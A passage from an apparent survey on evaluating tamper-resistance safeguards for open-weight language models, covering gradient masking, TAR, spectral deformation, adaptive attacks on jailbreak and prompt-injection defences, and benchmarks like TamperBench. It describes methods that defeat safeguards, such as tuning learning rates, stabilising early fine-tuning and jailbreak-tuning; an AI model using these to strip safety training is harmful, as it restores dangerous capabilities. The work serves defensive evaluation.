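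## Gradient masking: resistance that comes from a failing optimiser

Fine-tuning can also understate the risk because the attacker's optimiser breaks down. If the gradients are missing, random or enormous, an attack that follows them fails even though a change that would succeed exists. Researchers call the resulting appearance of robustness *gradient masking*.

For example, suppose the taxi model rounds the distance to a whole kilometre before multiplying it by 2. Reporting 2.9 kilometres instead of 3 doesn't change the predicted fare, so the gradient with respect to the distance is zero and gives FGSM no direction. But reporting 2.4 kilometres lowers the predicted fare from 6 euros to 4.

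Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms that masking takes in defences for images:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, because part of the defence has no useful derivative (like the rounding) or is numerically unstable.
- *Stochastic gradients* arise when the defence uses randomness, for instance by transforming each picture at random before classifying it. The gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next.
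- *Exploding or vanishing gradients* often arise when the defence runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output back in. The gradient is then a product of many factors, which can become enormous or shrink to almost nothing.

Defenders built these forms of masking into their methods, intentionally or not. A network can also learn to mask its gradients. After catastrophic overfitting, for example, the network's gradient at the original image makes FGSM step past the point where the loss is highest.

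### Nine defences for images

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist attackers with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. The six kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack. The seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, kept 55%. Its underlying principle gave no protection, but imperfections in the defence got in the way of the ideal attack.

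Athalye and colleagues fixed the attacks with modest changes. When computing the gradient, they substituted a smooth approximation for any step that had no derivative. If the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws.

The two defences without masking both used adversarial training. One of them, the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, close to the 45.8% they had reported. Adversarial training adds no component that would break the network's gradients, and it trains the network against an inner attack that follows those gradients. A network could still defeat that attack by masking, as FGSM-trained networks do when they collapse. But PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so it is much harder to mislead than FGSM, which takes a single big step. This is probably why the network could reduce its loss more easily by becoming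 robust than by masking.

### Warning signs, from inputs to weights

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest gradient masking. Most involve comparing two attacks, one of which can do everything the other can. If the more powerful attack does worse, its search must be failing. These signs apply to attacks on weights only where the same reasoning holds.

| Warning sign for inputs | Test on weights | Is the translation sound? |
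|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step ones | Compare short and long fine-tuning runs | Yes for the attacker's training loss, less so for accuracy |
| Gradient-free attacks beat gradient attacks | Compare direct weight edits with fine-tuning | Only with an undefended model as a control |
| Random search finds what gradients miss | Try random changes to the weights | Only a success is informative |
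| A larger limit doesn't help the attacker | Allow more fine-tuning steps | A rise counts against the defence, but a flat curve proves little |
| Unlimited attacks still fail | Allow enough training to build a new model | Yes, but seldom affordable |

An attacker who saves checkpoints during fine-tuning can't do worse by training for longer, because they can go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the loss on the attacker's own training text is much higher after 500 steps than after 10, the optimiser is failing. A drop in accuracy on test questions is a less reliable sign of this, because accuracy can also fall when the model memorises the text or loses its general ability.

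Fine-tuning could in principle reach any weights that a direct edit produces, so when an edit works and fine-tuning fails, this suggests that the optimiser failed to find those weights. But in the comparison by Kuo and colleagues, the weight edit also beat fine-tuning on the undefended model, by 22 points. The gap was 33 points for TAR but only 22 to 25 for Vaccine and SEAM, so only the TAR result suggests masking, and only weakly. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that users can also manipulate prompts or internal activations, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning. Success with these methods can show that an ability is still in the model, but not why fine-tuning failed to restore it.

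Random search is a weak test in both settings. With billions of weights, a random change is very unlikely to restore a particular skill, whether or not the gradients are useful.

Increasing the attack's budget is the easiest test to run. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the iterations doesn't make an attack on inputs more successful, and Zloczower and colleagues designed their 72 runs as the equivalent check for fine-tuning. A lack of improvement means less for weights, though. For images, it suggests that the attack has found about the worst change in the perturbation ball. A fine-tuning attack may instead be crossing a nearly flat stretch of the loss that ends in a steep drop, which Zloczower and colleagues describe as one way a defence might delay an attack. TAR's plateau of about 500 steps looked just like this to the attacker.

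An attack that can change a picture without limit should fool any classifier every time, so one that succeeds less than 100% of the time must be a poor attack. For weights, the equivalent is an attacker who has the resources to train a model from scratch. Researchers could test this on a small scale by training a small defended model and a randomly initialised copy on the same text. If the defended model learned more slowly, its weights would be hampering the optimiser, and an attacker would do better to start from random weights.

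### Exploding gradients in TAR

Qi and colleagues investigated why some of the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues ran on TAR worked so poorly. They plotted the attacker's loss and found a sharp spike in the first few steps, when the gradients were very large. They suspect these gradients caused updates big enough to break the model.

They then stabilised early training, so that the first updates were much smaller. The attacker's loss fell smoothly to near zero, and every repetition largely restored the model's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP. The attack still took 1,000 steps and about as much computation as before.

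TAR's plateau may have occurred because the attacker's first steps damaged the model and the rest of the run went into repairing it. Smaller first steps made the attack work reliably. If the region around the released weights had been the obstacle, they should have made the attack slower.

TAR's training objective would reward such an outcome. The tamper-resistance loss is low whenever the attacked model's entropy is high, which can happen either because the attack wrecked the model or because it made no progress. The outer loop also only had to destabilise training at the two learning rates that the simulated biology attackers used. However, nobody has shown that the outer loop learned to cause the explosion, and Qi and colleagues offer their account of the mechanism only as a suspicion.

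### A steep loss and a large step

The attack in the earlier one-weight example can fail in the same way. The attacker wants to bring the weight to $c$, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by $1-ah$, where $a$ is the learning rate and $h$ is the curvature. With $h=30$ and $a=0.1$, the factor is −2, so each step moves the weight past $c$ to a point twice as far away on the other side. If the weight starts at a distance of 2, it is 512 away after eight steps, and the attacker's loss has risen from 60 to almost 4 million.

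A defender who tried only this attack would report spectacular resistance. But at a learning rate of 0.02 the factor is 0.4, and the attack succeeds within a few steps:

| Curvature | Learning rate | Factor per step | Distance after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.81 |
| 30 | 0.1 | −2 | 64 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The attack converges whenever $a$ is below $2/h$, and at $a=1/h$ it reaches $c$ in one step, however steep the loss is. Divergence at one learning rate is therefore not evidence that a model is hard to retrain. At the lower rate, the steep loss is much easier to minimise than the shallow one.

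Steepness can still slow an attacker when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose the attacker has to move two weights, with curvatures of 30,000 and 1. A learning rate above 2/30,000 makes the steep weight diverge. At 1/30,000, the steep weight reaches its target in one step, but the shallow one takes about 20,800 steps to cover half its distance. The slowdown comes from the ratio between the curvatures, called the *conditioning* of the loss, and no single learning rate removes it. An attacker could remove it by giving each weight its own learning rate. Common optimisers do this approximately, but in a real network the steep directions usually mix many weights, so the correction is imperfect.

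### Trying several learning rates

The example suggests a direct test for masking, which is to repeat an attack over a range of learning rates and judge the defence by the one that works best. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, did this for ten earlier safeguards. They tried up to five learning rates, with three runs at each, and counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on the biology questions in WMDP. These are some of the results:

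| Model | Accuracy before attack | Steps at lowest rate tried | Steps at best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 93 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached in 510 | 23 |
| Unlearning with SAM | 27.5% | Not reached in 510 | 43 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached in 510 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 40.8% | Not reached in 510 | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR looks almost perfect, with an accuracy of 31% after 510 steps. At the best rate for the attacker, it fails after 66 steps. Most of its apparent strength therefore depends on the attacker's settings, but it still takes almost three times as many steps to fail as RMU, which starts from a similar accuracy.

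The filtered model resisted tampering longest, but for far fewer than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported. They used a stricter set of questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, this result supports the suspicion that their use of a single learning rate made filtering look stronger than it is.

### Slowing the optimiser on purpose

TAR's exploding gradients were probably an accident. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, 2025) proposed making training unstable deliberately, as a "lock" on the released weights. The 2026 paper, by largely the same researchers, gives the full theory.

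The two-weight network used earlier to discuss distance multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3. Suppose the input is 1, the right answer is 6, and the loss is half the squared error. The largest curvature at these weights is $2^2+3^2=13$, so gradient descent becomes unstable above a learning rate of about 0.15. Weights of 20 and 0.3 give the same output, but the curvature is about 400 and the limit falls to 0.005.

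Spectral deformation does something similar to a language model. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its *singular values*. The defender takes three steps:

1. Select a few layers of the model (five in most of the experiments).
2. Multiply the 25 largest singular values of each by a large number $\alpha$.
3. Insert a new layer next to each one that shrinks the same directions by $\alpha$, so the model's output doesn't change.

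The steep curvature should force an attacker to use a tiny learning rate. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a small enough update leaves them unchanged.

The deformation takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights. Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, it changed scores on ordinary benchmarks by no more than a point. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, attempts to restore an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B model's biology knowledge broke down at all five learning rates. Rosati and colleagues count a run as broken down when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, doubles. Runs with three optimisers that adjust to curvature also broke down once $\alpha$ was large enough.

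A smaller $\alpha$ can help the attacker. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer harmful questions, the undefended version took 293 steps to pass the 60% mark at the lowest learning rate. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, runs ended after 33 steps on average, at a mean harmfulness of 67%, although at least one of the three broke down. The deformation makes gradients larger, which speeds up any run that stays stable. With $\alpha$ at a million, every run broke down and the model remained almost harmless.

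### What the guarantee covers

Rosati and colleagues prove that a large singular value makes the loss steep somewhere. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\sigma_1$ denotes the largest singular value, then

$$\sigma_1(H)\ \ge\ q\,\sigma_1(B)$$

Here $B$ is the weight matrix that the defender deforms. The number $q$ depends on the data and the rest of the network, and it is larger when the directions that $B$ stretches most line up with those that the surrounding parts of the network stretch. Multiplying $\sigma_1(B)$ by 1,000 multiplies the bound by 1,000, unless the directions are at right angles, in which case the bound is zero. The defender can make a zero bound less likely by deforming more layers or more singular values.

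The step from a steep loss to a slow attack is weaker. For this, Rosati and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of steps in which gradient descent brings the size of the gradient down to $\epsilon$:

$$k=\frac{L^2\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

$L$ is at least as large as the steepest curvature, and $\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|$ is the distance to the attacker's goal. The paper describes $k$ as the number of steps needed, but the derivation shows only that $k$ steps are enough. In the one-weight example with $h=30$, a distance of 2 and $\epsilon=0.01$, the formula gives 36 million steps, while gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/30 needs one.

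Their formula for a faster method has the same limitation. The theorem bounds only the steepest curvature. Guaranteeing a slow attack would require showing that the directions the attacker needs stay shallow while others become steep, as in the example with two curvatures. Still, the experiments suggest that the defence does slow standard optimisers on the models tested.

The argument also assumes that the attacker trains the network in the form the defender released. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge the inserted layers with their neighbours. They also prove a more general limit that holds even if the defender disguises the deformation. An attacker can split each layer into $k$ layers, reducing a largest singular value of $M$ to $M^{1/k}$, so with $k=3$ a value of one million falls to 100.

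This requires the attacker to train a larger model, whose size grows in proportion to $k$. But $k$ grows only with the logarithm of $M$, so the defender gains little by choosing a very large $\alpha$. On a small model with all its layers deformed, raising $\alpha$ from 100,000 to 10 million increased the required size from about 4 times to 10 times that of the defended model. Each training step then took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These figures are an upper bound on the resources an attacker needs, but a defender would need a lower bound.

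### Whether a slower attack counts as security

The defender of an image classifier claims that no permitted change to an image fools the network. Some permitted changes still fool a masked network, so the claim is false. Athalye and colleagues add that a defender has to show that no attack method works, because an attacker needs only one.

This reasoning doesn't transfer directly to weights, because all tamper resistance works by making harmful weights harder to find. So a successful attack isn't enough reason to dismiss a defence that makes the optimiser fail. The valid objection to masking is that it adds so little difficulty. Once Qi and colleagues had worked out why training was unstable, breaking TAR's safeguard took no noticeable extra effort. Later attackers don't have to repeat that work if the first one publishes the settings or the retrained model.

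Rosati and colleagues recommend slowing the optimiser only to prevent accidents, not to stop motivated attackers. Users who might weaken a model's refusals by accident have no reason to restructure its layers first. But their method, spectral deformation, obstructs harmless training as much as harmful training. It protects these users by preventing them from adapting the model at all, and adaptation is one of the main reasons for releasing weights. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions could block training only on particular kinds of data.

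The 2025 proposal also compares the lock to digital rights management, which restricts copying of films and music. People can often break such restrictions, but anti-circumvention laws forbid it. A similar law might deter companies from unlocking a model or distributing tools for doing so, but it would be much less likely to deter someone who already intends to build a weapon. Interest in such locks continues. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, by Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, is also motivated by the concern that people may modify released weights for unauthorised uses.

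The sceptics currently have the better case on security against determined attackers. Nobody has established a minimum effort that an attack requires however the attacker trains or rewrites the model, and Rosati and colleagues argue that no defence can guarantee one just by slowing convergence. That conclusion is broader than their theorems, which assume bounded data and well-behaved network components. The researchers rule out other ways of slowing training, such as placing the model near a bad local minimum, mainly by citing evidence that such minima are rare and easy to escape. Their argument also doesn't cover a model that never learned the dangerous subject, because the attacker must then supply the missing knowledge as well as a working optimiser.

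## How defences are tested: adaptive attacks and worst-case reporting

Developers can badly misjudge their own defences, as Athalye and colleagues' re-tests of nine image defences show. The developers had run real attacks, but mostly ones suited to ordinary networks. To build an *adaptive attack*, a tester studies how a particular defence works and designs the attack to get around it.

Researchers working on images gradually settled on norms for testing defences. Some apply just as well to weights, but others have to change because each attack on weights is a training run.

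### How the norms arose for images

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019, and most of its items guard against a particular way of overestimating a defence. Restarting PGD from several random points reduces the risk that one unlucky start makes the attack fail. Tuning the step size helps avoid steps that are too small to cover the allowed range. If each pixel may change by up to 8, for example, twenty steps of 0.1 can move it by at most 2. Publishing the trained network lets other people try attacks that its developers didn't think of.

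The checklist by Carlini and colleagues also recommends that, when several attacks are used, a picture should count as correct only if the network withstands all of them. Suppose one attack fools a network on half of 100 pictures, and another fools it on the other half. The network has 50% accuracy under each attack, and 50% on average, but an attacker who tries both on every picture always succeeds, so the robust accuracy is 0%.

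In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all, even though the developers had tried to use adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated.

A minimum standard can be automated, though. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for a developer to choose, so a developer can't weaken the test by accident. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth changes random squares of the picture without using gradients, so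 it can expose gradient masking. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and offers many of the trained networks for download. Its maintainers exclude networks that behave randomly or lack useful gradients, because the standard attacks might fail on these even when the networks aren't robust. They also accept results from adaptive attacks that lower a defence's score, so a good score under AutoAttack is provisional.

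### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers forgot much of this when they turned to language models. Many test a defence on a fixed list of old malicious prompts, or run a general-purpose attack with little computation. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, where the user tries to get harmful answers from the model, and prompt injections, where someone hides instructions in a document or message that the model reads while working for another person.

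| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that screen text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

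Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues instead chose the method that seemed most likely to work against each defence, such as a gradient method, reinforcement learning or an evolutionary search. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of tasks, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants collectively succeeded every time.

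The attack on MELON shows most clearly how much adaptation adds. The search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with a full description of it. In the other cases, the new attacks also used more computation than the old ones, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

Nasr and colleagues point out that the best way to attack images was unusual for computer security, because a simple program, PGD, did better than any person could. Automatic attacks are less reliable on prompts, because text can't change by tiny amounts and a small change in wording can have unpredictable effects. Fine-tuning is more like attacking images, since weights can change smoothly and gradients usually work. A standard set of automatic attacks should therefore be more useful for weights than for prompts, though a person still has to notice when a defence makes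 the gradients fail.

### Re-running the tests of TAR and RepNoise

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise partly because the developers of both had stated clearly which attackers they meant to resist. The re-tests mostly kept to those kinds of attackers and used the models the developers had released. The researchers started with the developers' own attack code, then changed one detail at a time.

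The RepNoise attack code fed the harmful examples to the model in a fixed order, so repeating an attack gave the same result. In their first test, Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

For TAR, they worked around the data-loader fault and ran three of the original attacks five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the other raised accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP to about 45%. With five seeds, the best run of each attack raised accuracy from about 25% to over 60%, compared with 71% for the undefended model. The developers' reported results for both defences lay within the range of the new ones, so the original tests weren't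 wrong, but they included too few runs to show how often an attack works.

Attacks with the same settings also became more consistent and generally more successful when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' custom training code with a widely used library. For RepNoise, one likely reason is that the original code trained the model to predict the whole example, including the question and the blank padding after the answer, instead of only the harmful answer. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data used for both the defence and the attack, so the overlap could have helped either one.

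A model can also seem to have lost knowledge because of the test's format. The usual WMDP test presents each question as plain text and compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. TAR's first public biology model scored 24.0% on this test. Adding only a start-of-text marker raised its score to 39.8%. Qi and colleagues then put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers. Accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning.

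The undefended Llama-3 model's score fell from 71.1% to 56.5% when testers compared letter probabilities in the chat format, although the model hadn't forgotten anything. So a tester should confirm that a new prompt format works on an undefended model before treating a low score as evidence of unlearning.

The choice of general benchmarks can hide damage in the same way. The later TAR model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.7% to 55.0%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written answers, it fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, because the model often wrote nonsense. The safeguard also made the model more willing to help with other kinds of harmful requests. On one benchmark, its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

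Qi and colleagues also objected to the way Tamirisa and colleagues averaged their results. The version they examined had 28 test attacks, 20 of which fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the safeguard. If LoRA restored accuracy to 68% and the other 26 attacks reached only 30%, the average would be a reassuring 32.7%, even though any attacker could choose LoRA and get 68%. Adding more variants of the unsuccessful attacks would bring the average closer to 30% without making the model safer.

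### How Tamirisa and colleagues revised TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues found that the retain set for their first biology model contained many biology passages. Training on these had worked against the unlearning. They removed the passages and trained a new model, which scored between 24% and 28% on WMDP in all four prompt formats that Qi and colleagues compared.

The corrected model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning. The runs with different seeds that exceeded 60% were attacks on this model. It also often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi and colleagues measured this by having an older language model, GPT-2, predict each model's answers to 100 basic biology questions. GPT-2's average perplexity, which is higher when it predicts the text less well, was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one.

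Tamirisa and colleagues also weakened their claim, from resisting thousands of fine-tuning steps to resisting hundreds. The weaker claim fits the plateau of about 500 steps in their five re-runs, but not the 66 steps that Rosati and colleagues needed at the best learning rate. A claim about the number of steps should therefore state the range of settings it covers.

### Which norms carry over to weights

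| Norm for images | What it prevents | Equivalent for weights | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several random restarts | A misleading result from one unlucky start | Several seeds, reporting the attacker's best run | Directly |
| Tuned step size | An attack that stalls or overshoots | A search over a wide range of learning rates | Directly |
| Enough iterations | Stopping before the attack has done its worst | Measurements throughout a long run of stated length | With changes |
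| Worst case for each picture | An average that hides successful attacks | The most harmful attacked model that is still useful | With changes |
| Standard attack suite | Weak or badly tuned attacks | A shared set of tuned fine-tuning attacks | No full counterpart yet |
| Public trained networks | Claims that nobody can check | Public defended weights | Directly |

Asking for public weights is especially easy to justify, because these defences are meant to protect models that developers release. Qi and colleagues could re-test TAR and RepNoise only because the developers had published the defended models.

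A fine-tuning attack can succeed after a long plateau, so a tester should report the model's harmfulness and general ability at many points during the attack, and the length of the longest run tried. An attacker will keep the best checkpoint, so measuring only at the end can also miss a harmful model that later training ruined.

The worst case for each picture doesn't translate directly to weights either. An attacker on images can design a separate change for each picture, but a fine-tuning attack produces one model that has to answer every question. The fairer worst case for weights is therefore the best single attacked model. If a tester instead made ten attacked models and counted a four-choice question as correct whenever any of them got it right, about 94% of the questions would count as correct even if all ten models guessed independently. Kuo and colleagues used a milder version of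 this method when they counted a harmful request as successful if any of 96 weight edits worked.

The best result also depends on how many attacks the tester runs. If five runs with different seeds all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a success rate above 10% at that level takes 29 runs that all fail. A report that no attack succeeded therefore means little without the number of attempts.

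Reporting the best of many runs can also slightly exaggerate an attacker's success. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so a model that guesses will usually score within about 2.4 points of 25%. The best of 40 such models will score nearly 28% on average, by luck alone. The tester can avoid this by choosing the best model on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another.

Qi and colleagues' checklist for weights covers many of these points. They ask developers to report the worst result over several seeds, use well-tested attack software, and either test a wide range of attacks or narrow the claim. They also recommend checking for side effects with a broad set of benchmarks. Before developers claim that a model has unlearned something, Qi and colleagues say they should test it with a different prompt format and after fine-tuning on unrelated text.

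### A search for the best settings in TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to AutoAttack for weights. It tests how well 21 open models keep refusing harmful requests under nine attacks. Eight of the attacks are kinds of fine-tuning. Two of these use harmless text, to represent users who weaken a model by accident. The other six use harmful examples, including a set translated into French and three sets that attach a fixed phrase or framing to every request, a method called jailbreak-tuning. The ninth attack changes the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

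For each model and each fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings, with learning rates spanning a thousandfold range and runs of 16 to 1,024 steps. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Of the 40 attacked models, they kept the most harmful one that had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

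The limit on lost ability matters because, without it, the search could choose a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Such a model answers harmful requests, but its answers probably aren't much help.

All 21 models had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74, even with the limit. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models, though ordinary harmful fine-tuning did nearly as well, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.84.

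Five of the models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released. CRL, which trains a model to group its representations of harmful prompts together, reduced harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless text, but did not change average harmfulness under malicious attacks. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness by 0.12, the largest improvement, but the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

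Part of TAR's low score came from the scoring method, because 22% of its responses didn't give an answer letter. When a language model graded the full responses, TAR's accuracy was 24%, still far below that of the undefended model. TAR did refuse more often after malicious attacks, in 38% of cases compared with 10%, so its lower harmfulness didn't come only from bad answers.

Small models show why it helps to separate refusals from the quality of the answers. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness of 0.76, while the version with eight billion weights had 0.84. The two refused at almost the same rate (12% and 10%), but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and convincing because it was less capable, so its lower score didn't mean it was more resistant.

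Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four of the defences, including Booster and SDD, changed the undefended average by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others. Some of these results may reflect the particular training more than the method. For example, CTRL, which rewrites training data to make safe answers more predictable, almost destroyed a Llama model's general ability, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same kinds of data did about as much damage.

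The defences looked better against a deliberately weak attack that used 2% harmful examples and at most 64 steps. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings, it reduced harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, neither Booster nor a version of TAR brought harmfulness below 0.82, with or without tuning. Booster may be useful against brief or accidental fine-tuning even though it doesn't stop a determined attacker.

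TamperBench is still a minimum test, like AutoAttack. Its search adjusts general settings but isn't tailored to how each defence works. For example, the published settings don't include the gentler start to training that made attacks on TAR reliable. TAR's remaining advantage might shrink if the search included it. The experiments also cover refusals but not suppressed knowledge, so they can't replace a similar search on models that have unlearned a subject.

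### Measuring the whole attack in TamperTest

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, do test dangerous knowledge. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and measured each one every 100 steps. They define safety as the error rate on WMDP's biology questions, and capability as the average accuracy on three general tests. The *tamper resistance integral* multiplies the two at each point and averages the product over the attack:

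$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^1 \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Here $t$ is the fraction of the attack completed. Multiplying safety by capability before averaging can give a different result from averaging each one first. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless in the first half of an attack, and perfectly capable but completely unsafe in the second. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25. The integral is zero, because the model is never safe and capable at the same time.

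These are some of the scores:

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

TAR came last of the eleven, at 0.145 (the paper's text gives 0.161, which would also put it last). Its average safety was 0.917, equivalent to 8.3% accuracy on the biology questions. Since guessing gives 25%, the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. Its average capability, 0.144, was also below guessing, which Dahlgren and Muhamed describe as a collapse of capability. Some of this may again come from the answer format, which a second way of reading the answers could have revealed.

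Most differences further up the ranking are too small to mean much. Each test used 100 questions, so an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. The gap between latent adversarial training and the undefended model is 0.005, well within that uncertainty. The undefended model is also Llama 3.1, while the defended models are versions of Llama 3.

A more basic problem is that a model can score fairly well without resisting tampering at all. Suppose an undefended model answers 50% of the biology questions correctly and has a capability of 0.65. If fine-tuning changes neither, it scores 0.325, higher than every defended model in the table, even though the attacker has all its biology knowledge from the start. A model with the same capability that stayed at guessing level on biology would score about 0.49. The integral therefore combines how much a model knew at release with how well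 its safeguard survives.

The underlying curves are more useful for security than the single number. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and capability sometimes recover for a while during an attack instead of declining steadily, which measuring only before and after the attack would miss. With the same measurements, a tester could report the first step at which the model is both dangerous and useful. That number better reflects the effort an attacker needs, especially if the tester repeats the attack with many seeds and learning rates. Dahlgren and Muhamed used one learning rate for their main results, although they report that the scores stayed stable when they varied the attack settings.

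### Whether a full test costs too much

The search in TamperBench required 40 training runs for each of eight attacks, or 320 runs per model and 6,720 for all 21 models. To save computation, Hossain and colleagues used fixed settings for the attack on internal representations, because each run took seven or eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning run. They also tried only one or two attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion weights, with 30 combinations of settings each.

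For a developer who trains models from scratch, the full search of 320 attacks would still take only one or two percent as much computation as pretraining. Qi and colleagues estimate that a typical 1,000-step attack on TAR takes about $9\times10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, so 320 such attacks would take about $3\times10^{20}$. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, O'Brien and colleagues needed about $2\times10^{22}$ to pretrain each of their models, which are slightly smaller.

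The objection is more serious for university researchers, who develop many of these defences and start from a model that somebody else has trained. For them, testing a defence can take more computation than creating it. TAR simulates 48,000 steps of fine-tuning during training, while running 320 attacks of 1,000 steps each takes 320,000 steps.

A tester can often stop early, though, because one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of security. It makes sense to start with different prompt formats and short runs at several learning rates, and try longer attacks only on models that withstand these. Rosati and colleagues restored an unlearned model's biology knowledge in 23 steps, so rejecting that safeguard would not require 320 long runs. Several groups can also share the work when the weights are published.

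The stabilised attack on TAR showed that a weak test doesn't always need more computation. The attack came from the kind of investigation that a large automatic search can't replace, and investigating a few runs may make such a search unnecessary.

Researchers also disagree about what the test is for. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a lot of computation because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. They argue that a defence doesn't offer real computational security if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. By that standard, even surviving the 17-hour attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on two processors would be little evidence that a defence is secure.

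This standard suits a developer who claims to stop a well-funded attacker, but it is too strict as a general rule for weights, where even a modest delay may prevent accidents or casual misuse. A developer who can run only a small test can still make a useful claim, such as that the safeguard withstood one 500-step attack, run with 29 seeds at the attack's best learning rate.

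## The cost in ordinary performance, and what data and scale have bought

A safeguard can withstand strong attacks and still not be worth releasing if it makes the model much worse at ordinary work. Adversarial training on images reduces ordinary performance. For example, PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%. TAR also lowers general accuracy. Whether more data and larger models can reduce these drops in accuracy depends on what causes them.

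### A task where robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. As in the later example by Tramèr and Boneh, there is one strong value and many weak ones, but here the strong value matches the label (+1 or −1) only 95% of the time.

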